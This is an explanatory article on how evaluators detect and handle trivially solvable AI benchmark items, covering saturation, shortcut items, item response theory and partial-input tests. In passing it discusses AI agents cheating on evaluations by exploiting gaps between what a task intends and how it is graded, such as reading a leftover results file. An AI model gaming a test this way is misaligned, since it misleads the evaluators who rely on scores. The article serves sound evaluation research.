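# Trivially solvable items in AI benchmarks: how they are detected and whether to remove them

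## What makes a benchmark item trivial

A benchmark is a standard test for artificial intelligence (AI) systems, with a fixed set of questions or tasks and a rule for marking each one. Developers use benchmarks to measure the progress of new models, and companies and governments use the scores to decide which systems to adopt or regulate. Many benchmarks contain items that provide little information, either because every current model passes them or because a model can pass them without the ability that the benchmark's builders wanted to test. Both kinds are called trivial, and evaluators (the people who build and run benchmarks) disagree about what to do with them.

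### Items, scores and agents

An item is one question or task that is scored on its own, such as a multiple-choice question, a school mathematics problem, or a bug to fix in a program. Anthropic's engineering guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an item a "task" and defines it as a single test with "defined inputs and success criteria". A suite is a set of items whose results evaluators report together. A grader, often a short program, checks the result for each item and records a pass or a fail.

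The usual score is an average. Write 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, add up the marks x₁ to xₙ, and divide by the number of items:

score = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n

*New Report*, a 2026 notice from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the common practice of scoring a model by its proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items. A model that passes 396 of 500 items scores 79.2%. Each of a benchmark's n items counts for 1/n of the score, whether it takes a minute or a day of work.

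Models do not give the same answer every time, so careful evaluators run a model on each item several times and replace the single pass-or-fail score with a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. One pass, or even three in a row, is weak evidence of a perfect pass rate, because an agent that succeeds in 75% of its attempts will pass three times in a row about 42% of the time. Evaluators also compute an item's pass rate across models, which is the share of models that pass it.

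In a benchmark of n items, an item that every model passes adds 1/n to every score and does not change the gap between any two models. It has no discrimination, the evaluators' term for how well an item separates stronger models from weaker ones. An item that every model fails has none either, and *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) treats both kinds as using computing time without helping to tell models apart. "Trivial" refers only to the items that models pass, because an item they all fail can still be informative if a later model passes it or it turns out to be broken.

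Many newer benchmarks test agents. An agent is a language model combined with a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions, carries out the commands it writes and returns the results. Each agent item comes with an environment, typically an isolated computer with files and programs, where the agent may work for dozens of steps before its work is graded. The transcript records all the model's messages, reasoning and tool calls. Graders mostly check the end result, so two agents can get the same mark with very different transcripts.

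Whether a model passes an item can depend heavily on the scaffold. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problem reports from public software projects, and an agent passes an item if its repair gets through the project's tests. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the benchmark's public leaderboard with nine scaffolds, passing between 168 and 317 items. Different teams built those agents at different times, so the scaffold may not explain the whole gap. Still, a claim that every model passes an item applies only to the scaffolds people have tried.

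### What a pass is evidence of

Benchmark items matter mainly as a way to measure something else. GSM8K, for example, uses school word problems to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) uses it to illustrate the parts of a benchmark: a phenomenon of interest (the reasoning), a task that stands in for it (the word problems) and a metric (whether the answer matches exactly). Social scientists would call the reasoning a construct, which *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains as a theoretical quantity that, unlike a person's height, nobody can measure directly.

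Construct validity is the degree to which a test score supports claims about what the test is meant to measure. A driving test has it if the people who pass can drive. If half of them passed because the examiner always used the same quiet street, their marks would accurately record how they did on the test but would be poor evidence that they can drive.

The items in a benchmark are a sample from a much larger set that its builders could have written. NIST distinguishes benchmark accuracy, a model's performance on these particular questions, from generalized accuracy, its performance across the wider population of similar questions. The two will differ if the chosen items share a quirk that helps the model and that similar questions lack.

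In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) give a stricter condition for agent items, called task validity, under which an agent can solve an item if and only if it has the ability being tested. An item fails this condition if it is impossible or if a shortcut lets an agent solve it without that ability. Their example is τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark whose airline section includes requests that an agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. An agent that returned nothing passed those items and scored 38% on the section, ahead of an agent built on GPT-4o.

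Zhu and colleagues use a separate term, outcome validity, for whether a positive mark indicates that the agent completed the task. Tests that are too weak to reject an incorrect program repair, for example, lack outcome validity. The distinction helps whoever has to fix the item, but it makes no difference to someone reading the score, because either way an agent without the ability has passed.

### Saturated items and shortcut items

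A saturated item requires the ability it is meant to test, and all or nearly all models in a stated group pass it by using that ability. A shortcut item is one that a model can pass without the ability. The two kinds of item can be very similar.

Suppose an item reads: "Run the supplied analysis script and report the number it prints." The folder holds the script and a data file, but the script needs an old version of a software library and looks for the data in a directory that does not exist. The agent has to install the old version and correct the path before the script will run and print 0.83. The evaluator wants to measure whether agents can get other people's code to run. Two years ago most agents gave up during the installation, but now every agent succeeds, so the item is saturated.

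The same item becomes a shortcut item if one more file is in the folder. Suppose whoever prepared the item ran the script to find the right answer and forgot to delete the output, a text file called "results" that contains the number 0.83. An agent can open the file and report the number without using the script, even though the item's wording, script, correct answer and grader are unchanged.

If a dozen current models each attempt both versions ten times and never fail, the pass rate is 100% for both. With the clean folder, the evaluator can conclude that these models can run a troublesome script. With the leftover file, the evaluator can conclude only that they can either run the script or read a text file. Some of them may well have run the script, but the evaluator can't tell which from the pass rate. Nor can the evaluator tell from it that only the second version needs fixing, by deleting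 the leftover file.

A low pass rate does not prove that an item is sound. A model may be able to pass an item either by running a script or by finding the answer in a results file in the same folder. If half the models cannot run the script and never open the file, the pass rate falls to 50%. The item then appears to separate strong models from weak ones, when it partly separates models that look around the folder from models that do not. The airline section of τ-bench, for example, contained a shortcut at a time when a GPT-4o agent still failed most of its items.

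Whether an item has a shortcut depends on what the evaluator meant to test. Reading a file of existing results would not be a shortcut if the aim were to see whether an agent can find those results in a messy folder. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a post from a NIST research centre, Hamin and Edelman similarly define cheating as a model exploiting a gap between what a task "is intended to measure and its implementation". Their definition concerns the model's conduct, but the gap is a property of the item and exists even if no model has exploited it.

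Saturation also depends on the reference models, the ones used to judge it. *MMGist* (2026), a benchmark of questions about images, counts an item as saturated when models "spanning a wide capability range consistently solve it", so weaker models must solve it too. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) requires only that the three strongest models from the preceding half-year answer correctly. A hard item that only the leading models pass would be saturated under the second rule but not the first. Both rules consider only whether answers are correct, so shortcut items can be counted as saturated unless someone screens for them separately.

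### How a suite fills with trivial items

Saturation is a property of a whole benchmark. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top models' scores are too close to distinguish statistically and are near the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models are tied well below that level, the paper calls this stagnation, since a new kind of model may yet pull ahead. It found a high degree of saturation in 29 of 60 language-model benchmarks.

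Liu and colleagues counted the SWE-bench Verified items that some systems solve and others don't. About 94% of the items fit this description across all 134 systems on the leaderboard, which date from 2023 to 2025, but far fewer do when only the leading systems are compared.

| Systems compared | Items all of them pass | Items none of them passes | Items that still divide them |
|---|---|---|---|
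| Top 50 | 146 | 35 | 319 |
| Top 20 | 250 | 41 | 209 |
| Top 10 | 285 | 51 | 164 |
| Top 5 | 334 | 60 | 106 |

Part of this pattern is arithmetic, since five systems will have more solved items in common than fifty will. But the leading systems also overlap more than chance would predict from their scores. When Liu and colleagues compared pairs of leading systems, the stronger one typically passed 93.5% of the items that the weaker one passed, against about 77% if successes were spread randomly across items. Better systems mostly solve the items that other good systems solve, plus a few more, so the set of items they all solve grows.

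Most of the 285 items that all of the top ten systems pass seem to be saturated rather than faulty. Before any of these systems existed, human annotators estimated how long each repair would take. They estimated under fifteen minutes for 49% of the 285 items and more than four hours for none. For the 51 items that all ten systems fail, they estimated more than an hour for a third. Faulty items would probably not track estimated human effort this way, though the pattern cannot rule out a shortcut in any single item.

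These items were informative until models improved. Across the full range of systems, the items that no longer distinguish between the top ten systems were better, on average, at separating strong systems from weak ones than the 164 items that still distinguish between the top ten.

Better models also expose shortcuts that were in a benchmark from the start, because weaker agents may fail before they can use a leftover answer. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports this for CORE-Bench, a benchmark about re-running research code. For example, if a task's folder contained a results file with the answer, an agent that could not navigate the folder would never open it. A rising score can therefore reflect both real ability and newly reachable shortcuts, and a score near the ceiling may reflect plenty of both.

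Akhtar and colleagues argue that saturation is not bad in itself. If a benchmark is valid and many models score near the top, they have mastered the task. Saturation is a problem when scores cluster for some other reason, for instance because the benchmark is too small or too shallow to register the remaining differences between models.

Some evaluators remove trivial items because, as *MMGist* argues, they bring scores closer together and make testing more expensive. Some keep them because a pass still records what a model can do, and because a regression suite, a set of items that a system is expected to pass, shows when a later version has lost an ability. Others repair them, as *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes for Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, or separate them from harder items, as *ComponentBench* (2026) does with a second suite of only hard items.

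## Finding trivial items from pass rates

The easiest way to look for trivial items is to use results that evaluators already have. They put these in a table with a row for each model and a column for each item, where each cell holds a pass, a fail or a pass rate. An item that every model passes may be saturated or have a shortcut. The table can't distinguish between the two, but it helps evaluators quickly decide which items to look at first.

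### Counting the pairs an item separates

Suppose N models attempt an item once each and k of them pass. The item separates each model that passes from each of the N − k models that fail, which gives k(N − k) pairs. With twelve models, an item that six pass separates 36 of the 66 pairs, the most possible. An item that eleven pass separates 11 pairs, and an item that all twelve pass separates none.

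In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) applied this count to IndiaFinBench, a benchmark of 406 questions about Indian financial regulations, using answers from twelve language models. All twelve passed 143 items and all twelve failed 5, so 148 items, more than a third of the benchmark, did not separate any models. The 134 items that between four and nine models passed make up 33% of the benchmark but account for 68.9% of the separated pairs, added up over all items.

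| Models that pass the item | Pairs each item separates | Number of items | Share of separating power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 or 0 | 0 | 148 | 0% |
| 11 or 1 | 11 | 72 | about 13% |
| 10, 3 or 2 | 20 to 27 | 52 | about 18% |
| 4 to 9 | 27 to 36 | 134 | 68.9% |

A rule such as "drop every item with a pass rate above 90%" can easily discard too much. An earlier draft of Pall's analysis made this mistake by treating items that eleven of the twelve models passed as uninformative, like those that all twelve passed. An item that only one model fails cannot help compare the other eleven, but it is evidence about the model that fails it.

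The difficulty labels in IndiaFinBench could not have identified its 143 unanimous items. IndiaFinBench labelled each item easy, medium or hard by the number of reasoning steps it seemed to need, but accuracy fell steadily from easy to hard for only three of the twelve models. Pall concludes that writing items to cover a subject is a different aim from writing them to tell models apart.

The counts also depend on the grader. Pall counted passes with a program that compares each answer with a reference answer. The program marked 99 of DeepSeek-R1-Distill's answers wrong, but a small language model judging the same answers accepted 93 of them. The language model makes mistakes too, and Pall treats neither grader as ground truth. Still, some of the 134 most useful items may separate models partly by how they word their answers.

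Another part of the benchmark has 62 items that ask whether two passages contradict each other, and the correct answer is "No" for 53 of them. A program that always answered "No" would score 85.5% on this part, higher than two of the twelve models scored. A unanimous pass on one of these 53 items therefore doesn't show whether the models compared the passages or just tend to answer "No".

k(N − k) doesn't depend on which models pass. An item that the six weakest models pass and the six strongest fail separates 36 pairs, the same number as if the six strongest had passed and the six weakest had failed. Luck can also produce a high count. If all twelve models had an even chance of passing an item, it would separate 33 pairs on average, and none of those separations would reflect a difference between the models. To deal with this, evaluators can make more attempts at each item or check whether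 the models that pass it also do well on other items.

### How many attempts it takes

A perfect record over a few attempts can be luck. If a model's true pass rate on an item is 90%, it passes three times out of three with probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. In a suite of 100 such items, the model would have a perfect record on about 73 after three attempts at each, even though it fails each item 10% of the time.

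Even if many models each pass an item once, some of them might fail it on another attempt. If each of twelve models had a 90% chance of passing an item, all twelve would pass it 28% of the time. Pall collected one answer per model and question, but limited this kind of luck by using a setting that makes a model give nearly the same answer every time. Evaluators of agents mostly can't rely on such a setting, because a long task leaves many more chances for two attempts to diverge.

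The next table gives the lowest true pass rate that would produce an unbroken run of successes at least 5% of the time. An evaluator who sees such a run can reasonably rule out lower rates, but not higher ones.

| Attempts, all successful | Lowest plausible pass rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 16 | 83% |
| 208 | 98.6% |

These numbers of attempts are realistic. *OpenGameEval* (Turkel, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on changing computer games in Roblox's editor. In a typical item, the agent has to change an existing racing game so that races last 20 laps. Thirteen models each made 16 attempts at each of 84 core items, for a total of 208 attempts per item. Four items had no failures, and six had no successes. Those six can be solved, since a solution written by a person passes the checks for each.

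That leaves 74 items that show any difference between the models. Turkel and colleagues still keep all 84 in the score because the other ten do not change any model's rank.

A run of 208 successes makes it very likely that these models nearly always pass. The 98.6% figure is for the models taken together, and each made only 16 attempts, so a single model's true rate could be nearer 83%. The successes do not make it likely that the models did the required work. Turkel and colleagues also ran the checks on games that no agent had touched, and an untouched game passed the checks for one of the four items that the models always passed. That item asks for a limit on a player's speed on a merry-go-round. An agent can therefore pass it by doing nothing, and more attempts would not have revealed this shortcut.

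An agent that does nothing also passes three other core items, but the models failed those on between 9% and 22% of their attempts. They failed by changing a game that already met the request and breaking it. An evaluator would consider these three items reasonably informative from their pass rates alone. The items measure whether an agent leaves a working game alone, although their wording asks for a new feature.

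Even with 16 attempts, luck affects the results. Turkel and colleagues counted an item as solved by a model if the model passed it in most of its attempts. Of the items, 27 were solved by all five leading models and 58 by at least one. They then simulated five models with identical abilities, setting each item's pass rate to the average of the real five. In a typical simulation, 37 items were solved by all five models and 47 by at least one, so luck alone would make identical models disagree about roughly ten items. The real models disagreed about 31, which is too many for luck alone to explain, but an evaluator could not be sure whether the disagreement on any one of those items came from luck or a real difference in ability.

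### Difficulty, discrimination and information

Item response theory is a statistical method from educational testing that uses the whole table at once. It estimates an ability for each model and a difficulty for each item, on the same scale, and a discrimination for each item. In its common two-parameter form, the probability that a model passes an item is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty passes half the time. As ability rises above that point, P approaches 1, and does so faster when a is larger. The ability scale has no natural unit, so statisticians usually set the standard deviation of the models' abilities to 1.

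The formula leads to a measure of how much an attempt at an item contributes to the estimate of a model's ability. A small rise in ability changes the pass probability by aP(1 − P) times the size of the rise. The result of a single attempt also varies by chance, with variance P(1 − P). Statisticians define information as the square of the first quantity divided by the second, which gives

information = a²P(1 − P)

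When an item with discrimination a = 1 has a difficulty equal to the model's ability, the probability of a correct answer, P, is 0.5 and the item's information is 0.25. If the item's difficulty is four units below the model's ability, P is 0.982 and the information is 0.0177, about a fourteenth as much. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. The standard error is therefore 0.4 with 25 well-matched items but 1.5 with 25 items that are four units too easy, which is larger than the typical spread between models.

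By this measure, an item always provides some information, because P never quite reaches 1. An item is too easy only for models whose ability is far above its difficulty. The same item would be well matched to a model four units weaker.

The pair count, k(N − k), equals N²p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that pass the item, so it has the same shape as the P(1 − P) in the information formula. Item response theory adds the discrimination parameter a. The estimate of a is high when the models that pass an item are mostly the ones that do well on other items, and near zero when weak models pass as often as strong ones, even if the item splits the models evenly.

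Discrimination can be high at almost any pass rate. Turkel and colleagues fitted the two-parameter formula to their results and found seven items with discrimination clearly above that of the typical item, at pass rates from 14% to 90%. The item at 90% asks the agent to fix an error message about a missing function. The proper fix is to write a function that returns the drivers in a race, but an agent can also just make the message go away. A rule that dropped items with high pass rates might have removed this item. Among 22 items of middling difficulty, pass rate and discrimination were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.12), so benchmark builders can't get discriminating items just by aiming for a 50% pass rate.

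Item response theory can't reliably estimate discrimination for items that every model passes or every model fails, even though these are the easiest to spot by eye. In the same analysis, the six items that no model passed were among the twelve with the highest estimated discrimination. If every model fails an item, the curve for P has to stay near zero across the whole range of abilities, and any curve, steep or shallow, will do that if its difficulty is high enough. The results can't show which curve is right, so the estimate of a comes from the researchers' assumptions. The same problem affects an item that every model passes, because any curve will fit if its difficulty is low enough. Evaluators should therefore find unanimous items by counting and use item response theory only to judge the rest.

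Thirteen models are also very few for estimating item parameters, and Turkel and colleagues treat their fit as a diagnostic rather than a precise measurement. When they loosened its starting assumptions, the order of the items by discrimination hardly changed, but the highest value fell from 13.0 to 2.8. Dropping every item below a fixed discrimination, such as 0.5, would therefore make little sense, because the values depend on how the researcher set up the statistical model. Dropping the lowest tenth would be easier to defend, because the order is more stable than the values.

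### Flagging items with zero discrimination

Some researchers would like to find useless items automatically by looking for a discrimination (a) of exactly zero. Ability has no effect on the probability of passing such an item, so the item cannot help tell models apart. *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (Qu, Heng and colleagues, 2026) presents a fast method for fitting the two-parameter model without allowing negative discrimination. When the best-fitting value would otherwise be negative, the method sets the estimate to zero and flags the item as redundant.

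To test this, Qu and colleagues simulated the results of 1,000 models on 1,000 items. They gave between 5% and 50% of the items a true discrimination of zero and checked whether their method and three or four others could find them. None of the methods flagged an item that did discriminate, but they all missed useless items, estimating a small positive discrimination for them instead of zero.

The methods tend to flag too few items, although the paper's phrase "over-reject the null" could suggest the opposite. The null hypothesis is that an item has zero discrimination, so rejecting it means keeping the item. A likely reason for the error is that the estimate for a useless item would fall below zero only about half the time, and only those estimates end up at exactly zero. The rest land slightly above it.

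On this evidence, a flag from such a method is a fairly safe reason to inspect an item, but the absence of a flag is only weak evidence that the item is useful. Flags may be less reliable on real benchmarks than in the simulation, where the useful items had discriminations between 0.5 and 1, well above zero. Real benchmarks probably also contain items that discriminate only slightly, and a method could flag some of those by mistake.

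Software for item response theory can also fail on benchmarks with many trivial items. *mirt*, a widely used program, failed to produce estimates for four of the six benchmarks that Qu and colleagues took from a public leaderboard with 2,211 models. In their simulations, it failed when 40% or more of the items had zero discrimination. They attribute such failures to patterns in the results, such as items on which nearly all models get the same mark. The new method did not have this problem.

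A more basic problem is that the formula assumes a single ability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, including some that test whether a model refuses harmful requests and others that test whether it avoids refusing harmless ones. Models that did well on one kind tended to do badly on the other. If a suite mixed the two kinds of item, no single ability could account for both sets of results. A method that forbids negative discrimination would push the discrimination estimates for one kind towards zero, and an evaluator who deleted the flagged items would lose a real measurement. Zero discrimination indicates that results on an item do not track results on the rest of the suite, which can happen even when the item is not trivial.

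### Measuring the saturation of a whole benchmark

All these methods need results for each item. When only total scores are public, evaluators can still assess whether a benchmark as a whole is saturated. Akhtar and colleagues built an index for this that runs from 0 to 1, where higher values mean more saturation. Calculating it takes five steps.

1. Take the scores of the five best models. Call the highest s₁ and the fifth-highest s₅, and write them as fractions.
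2. Discount the number of items. In place of the real number n, use its square root, so that a benchmark of 100 items counts as 10.
3. Estimate the standard error of the gap between the two scores: SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n].
4. Divide the gap by the standard error: R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE.
5. Compute the index: S = exp(−R²).

If the first and fifth models are tied, R is 0 and the index is 1. As the gap between their scores grows relative to the standard error, the index falls towards 0. Akhtar and colleagues label values from 0.01 up to 0.3 as low saturation, from 0.3 up to 0.7 as moderate, from 0.7 up to 0.9 as high, and 0.9 or above as very high.

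If the best model scores 98% on a 100-item benchmark and the fifth-best scores 94%, the terms s₁(1 − s₁) and s₅(1 − s₅) are 0.0196 and 0.0564, which add up to 0.076. Dividing this sum by 10 and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.087, more than twice the 0.04 gap between the scores. R is 0.46 and the index is about 0.81, which counts as high saturation. Without the discount, the divisor is 100 instead of 10, so the standard error falls to 0.028, R rises to 1.45, and the index is about 0.12, which counts as low.

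The verdict on this benchmark therefore depends on whether the item count is discounted, a choice that cannot be determined from its scores. Akhtar and colleagues introduced the discount because their benchmarks ranged from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and with the actual item counts the largest ones would have had tiny standard errors and very low index values. That is reasonable in a study that compares benchmarks. But the discount treats a 100-item benchmark as if it had fewer items, so the result is no longer the standard error of the scores in the ordinary sense.

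In the paper's own check, only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18.3%) kept the same label when the discount was removed. For example, the top and fifth-ranked models on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, score 99.2% and 98.2%, and its index would fall from 0.92 to about 0.14 without the discount. The order of the benchmarks changed much less, with a rank correlation of 0.92 between the two versions. The index is therefore more useful for comparing how saturated benchmarks are than for declaring a particular benchmark saturated.

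A low index value also does not mean that the leading models are clearly different. In the usual statistical test, a gap is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors, which corresponds to an index of about 0.02. The undiscounted gap in the example is 1.45 standard errors, so it would fail that test even though its index of 0.12 is labelled low.

The study classifies 29 benchmarks as highly saturated. All had a discounted index of at least 0.7, and 14 had at least 0.9. Some of them are far from solved. LiveBench, whose questions change regularly, had an index of 0.99 with top scores of only about 79%, and Akhtar and colleagues describe it as stagnating rather than saturated. The index uses the best score so far as the ceiling, so it cannot distinguish a solved benchmark from one on which the leading models are stuck at the same level.

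The study also looked for features that protect a benchmark from saturation. Of the benchmarks more than five years old, 54.5% were saturated, compared with 42.9% of those released in the previous two years, but this trend was not statistically significant. Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Benchmarks with more items also had lower saturation values, partly because a larger n reduces the standard error in the formula, even after the discount.

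Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference between public benchmarks and private ones, whose builders keep the questions secret, and they advise builders not to rely on secrecy alone. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out that secrecy offers substantial protection.

Desai and colleagues used a different test and got a very different result. Before analysing their 56 benchmarks, they removed those on which the best model was barely ahead of the median model, with a normalized gap below 0.05, and only four failed this check. The two studies used different models and mostly different benchmarks, so their figures are not directly comparable. The tests also measure different things, since a benchmark can easily separate the best model from the median one after it has stopped separating the best five from each other.

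The index also leaves out evidence in the table of models by items, because its standard error is calculated as if the models had taken different tests, when they attempted the same items. Turkel and colleagues compared their 13 models, which form 78 pairs, in two ways. Using the margins of error around the separate scores, they could not tell any two models apart. When they compared each pair item by item, 34 pairs differed significantly, because this method removes the variation that comes from some items being harder than others for all the models.

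The index also can't be used to identify individual items, because it is calculated only from two scores and the number of items. On a benchmark of 100 items, two models that score 98% and 94% could both pass the same 94 items, or they could fail entirely different items and have only 92 passes in common. To find out which items both models pass, an evaluator has to go back to the table.

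## Finding trivial items by altering the item or withholding part of it

An experiment can often show why every model passes an item, which a table of pass rates can't. The evaluator changes one thing, runs the models again and checks whether they still pass. In the earlier example, an agent has to get a script to run and report the number it prints, 0.83, but a leftover results file contains the same number. If the evaluator deletes the file and the agents still report 0.83, they can run the script, and the item is saturated. If they start to fail, they had probably been reading the file. The evaluator could also keep the file and edit the data so that the script prints 0.61. Agents that run the script would then report 0.61, while agents that read the file would still report 0.83.

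Each kind of change lets the evaluator draw a different conclusion. Changing the wording or data while keeping the work the same shows whether an item is easy only by accident, for example because a model has memorized the answer to one version. Withholding something the item is supposed to require, such as the question, an image or a set of instructions, shows whether a model can pass without it. Changing the agent, such as by giving it different prompts or tools, shows whether results on the item reflect the difference the evaluator wants to measure.

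### Withholding a helper document

*SkillLearnBench* (Zhong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combined withholding with rewording to choose its items. The benchmark compares methods that models use to write their own skills, which are documents that tell an agent how to do a particular kind of job. An item that agents pass without a skill is no use for this comparison, because a good skill and a bad one would get the same result.

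The benchmark has 20 tasks, such as filling in court forms or analysing financial data. Each task is a family of two to six items that require the same work but differ in their data, numbers or phrasing, which makes 100 items in all. Zhong and colleagues adapted 17 of the tasks from an earlier benchmark, SkillsBench, and edited them by hand until every item met two conditions:

1. An agent attempts the item ten times without a skill and passes no more than five times.
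2. The same agent, or one with a stronger model, passes at least once with a skill that a person wrote.

The first condition excludes items that agents can already do, and the second excludes items that are broken or impossible.

Zhong and colleagues excluded tasks such as citation-check, in which an agent must find the fake citations in a bibliography file. Agents could do this by searching the web and comparing the results with the file. To check that the task was not easy by accident, the team made similar items with other data, rephrased and shortened the instructions, and added boundary cases, such as posters and blog posts that are hard to find through Google Scholar. Their rule was to exclude any task that agents could still solve without a skill after all these changes, because its simplicity was then "structural rather than incidental".

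These checks gave no sign that citation-check has a shortcut in the usual sense, since the agents still had to search and compare. It is trivial only as a test of skills and could serve well in a benchmark of citation checking, at least until agents saturate it.

In another task, travel planning, the problem was the document. The original skill mainly told agents to call ready-made Python scripts, which a capable agent could learn to use by reading the code. Zhong and colleagues kept the task and wrote a new skill that explains how to plan an itinerary around a traveller's constraints. So when an agent does equally well with and without a document, the item may be solvable without help or the document may be unhelpful, and the evaluator has to read both to find out which.

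In the main experiment, an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 10% without skills and 75% with the human-written ones. Skills can therefore make a difference on the selected items, but the result doesn't measure how much they help in general, because the team chose the tasks and rewrote the documents to make the documents matter.

### What ten attempts can miss

Ten attempts are a small sample, so a screen like this one lets some easy items through by luck. If an agent's true pass rate without the skill is p, the chance that it passes at most five times out of ten is

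P(at most 5) = Σ C(10, k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0 to 5

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k attempts succeed.

| True pass rate without the skill | Chance that the item gets through |
|---|---|
| 50% | 62% |
| 60% | 37% |
| 70% | 15% |
| 80% | 3% |

A single item that the agent passes 60% of the time therefore gets through more than a third of the time. A family of five such items would get through intact less than 1% of the time. But Zhong and colleagues edited items to meet the condition, and each retest gives an item another chance to get through by luck. If an edit leaves the true pass rate at 60%, the item has a 60% chance of getting through at least one of two screens. The overall score of 10% without skills suggests that few borderline items got in this way.

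The second condition is looser. An agent that passes an item 40% of the time without a skill has a 78% chance of passing at least once in three attempts with it, even if the skill doesn't help. A stricter screen would run the agent equally often with and without the skill and compare the two pass rates.

### Hiding the question

With multiple-choice questions, evaluators can go further and hide the question, showing the model only the answer options. Researchers call this a partial-input test. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, trace the idea to two 2018 studies of natural language inference, a task where a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Gururangan and colleagues found that the people who wrote the sentences had used words that hinted at the answer. Poliak and colleagues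 showed that a model given only the second sentence could use such words to do better than chance.

The same weakness is common in recent benchmarks. Song and Park tested three small open models on 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks, before and after replacing every word of the questions with a placeholder. With four options per question, guessing gives 25%. Average accuracy fell from 60.2% to 32.5% on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, but only from 73.3% to 58.0% on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a short text. On CommonsenseQA it fell from 83.4% to 26.7%, close to guessing.

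A model can do much better if it first learns what right answers tend to look like. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the small model Qwen3-4B to pick the right option without seeing the question, then tested it on held-out questions. The last column of the table corrects for guessing. It assumes that the model either identifies the answer or guesses at random, so the share of answers it identifies is (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), where chance is the accuracy expected from random guessing.

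| Benchmark | Guessing | Accuracy from the options alone | Share recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% | 19% |
| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% | 34% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% | 66% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% | 91% |

Two of these benchmarks were meant to improve on older ones. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question instead of MMLU's four, and GPT-4 Turbo wrote the additional wrong options. This made guessing less effective but seems to have made the right answers easier to spot. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag. Models prompted with only the options did worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but after training, Qwen3-4B scored 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

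Prompting alone can therefore miss many trivial items. Without training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when given only the answer options. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) makes the same point about image questions and proposes a way to score how predictable each answer is without the image. The designer removes the images, splits the benchmark into several parts, trains a model on all but one, and tests it on the part left out, repeating this until every part has been left out once. On MMMU, whose questions don't follow templates, removing the most predictable questions had about the same effect as removing questions at random.

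A high score from a trained model shows that a shortcut exists, but not that the models on a leaderboard use it. Chandak and colleagues note that a model shown both the question and the options doesn't have to rely on the options alone.

### Hiding the passage or the image

Reading tests often require less reading than their designers intended. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked three models 3,972 questions about long articles from the QuALITY benchmark without showing them the articles. For 49.7% of the questions, at least two of the three models answered correctly, compared with the 15.6% expected if all three had guessed among the four options. The share was 64.4% on RACE, which uses shorter passages from school exams.

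Eltahir and colleagues dropped the QuALITY questions that failed this test. Another model, Qwen3-8B, then answered 33% of the remaining questions correctly without the articles, compared with 25% for guessing. The filter had removed most, but probably not all, of the shortcuts this model could use. Applying the same filter to RACE would have left too few questions per passage for the rest of the study, so the team kept all the RACE questions.

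Questions about images have the same problem. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four leading models of the time, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, the questions from six image and video benchmarks without the images or videos. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy. They often described an imagined image in detail and reasoned from it. Asadi and colleagues also trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on questions about chest X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it did better than both the leading models and radiologists, even though they could all look at the X-rays.

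When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, it scored lower on all three benchmarks they tried than when they left the image out without comment. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in 5. They suggest that a model answers more cautiously when it is told to guess, and so makes less use of hidden patterns in the questions. The better method for checking whether a shortcut exists is the one that gives the higher score, which here means not mentioning the missing image.

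The number of questions removed also depends on the removal rule. Asadi and colleagues propose dropping every question that at least one of the compared models answers correctly without the image. With three models, this left only 23% to 26% of the questions in three benchmarks. But one of these, MedXpertQA-MM, has five options per question, so if three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. The rule would discard about half of such a benchmark even if it contained no shortcuts. Removing a question only when at least two of the three models answer correctly, as Eltahir and colleagues did, would reduce the expected loss from guessing to about 10%.

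Scores on the remaining questions are also hard to interpret. On one of the three benchmarks, MicroVQA, GPT-5.1's score fell from 61.5% to 15.4% with the images restored, below the 20% expected from guessing among five options. The filter keeps only questions that the model has already answered wrongly once, and a model that relies on the same guesses when given the image will get many of them wrong again. Asadi and colleagues therefore use these scores to compare the models used in the filter, not to measure how well each one interprets images.

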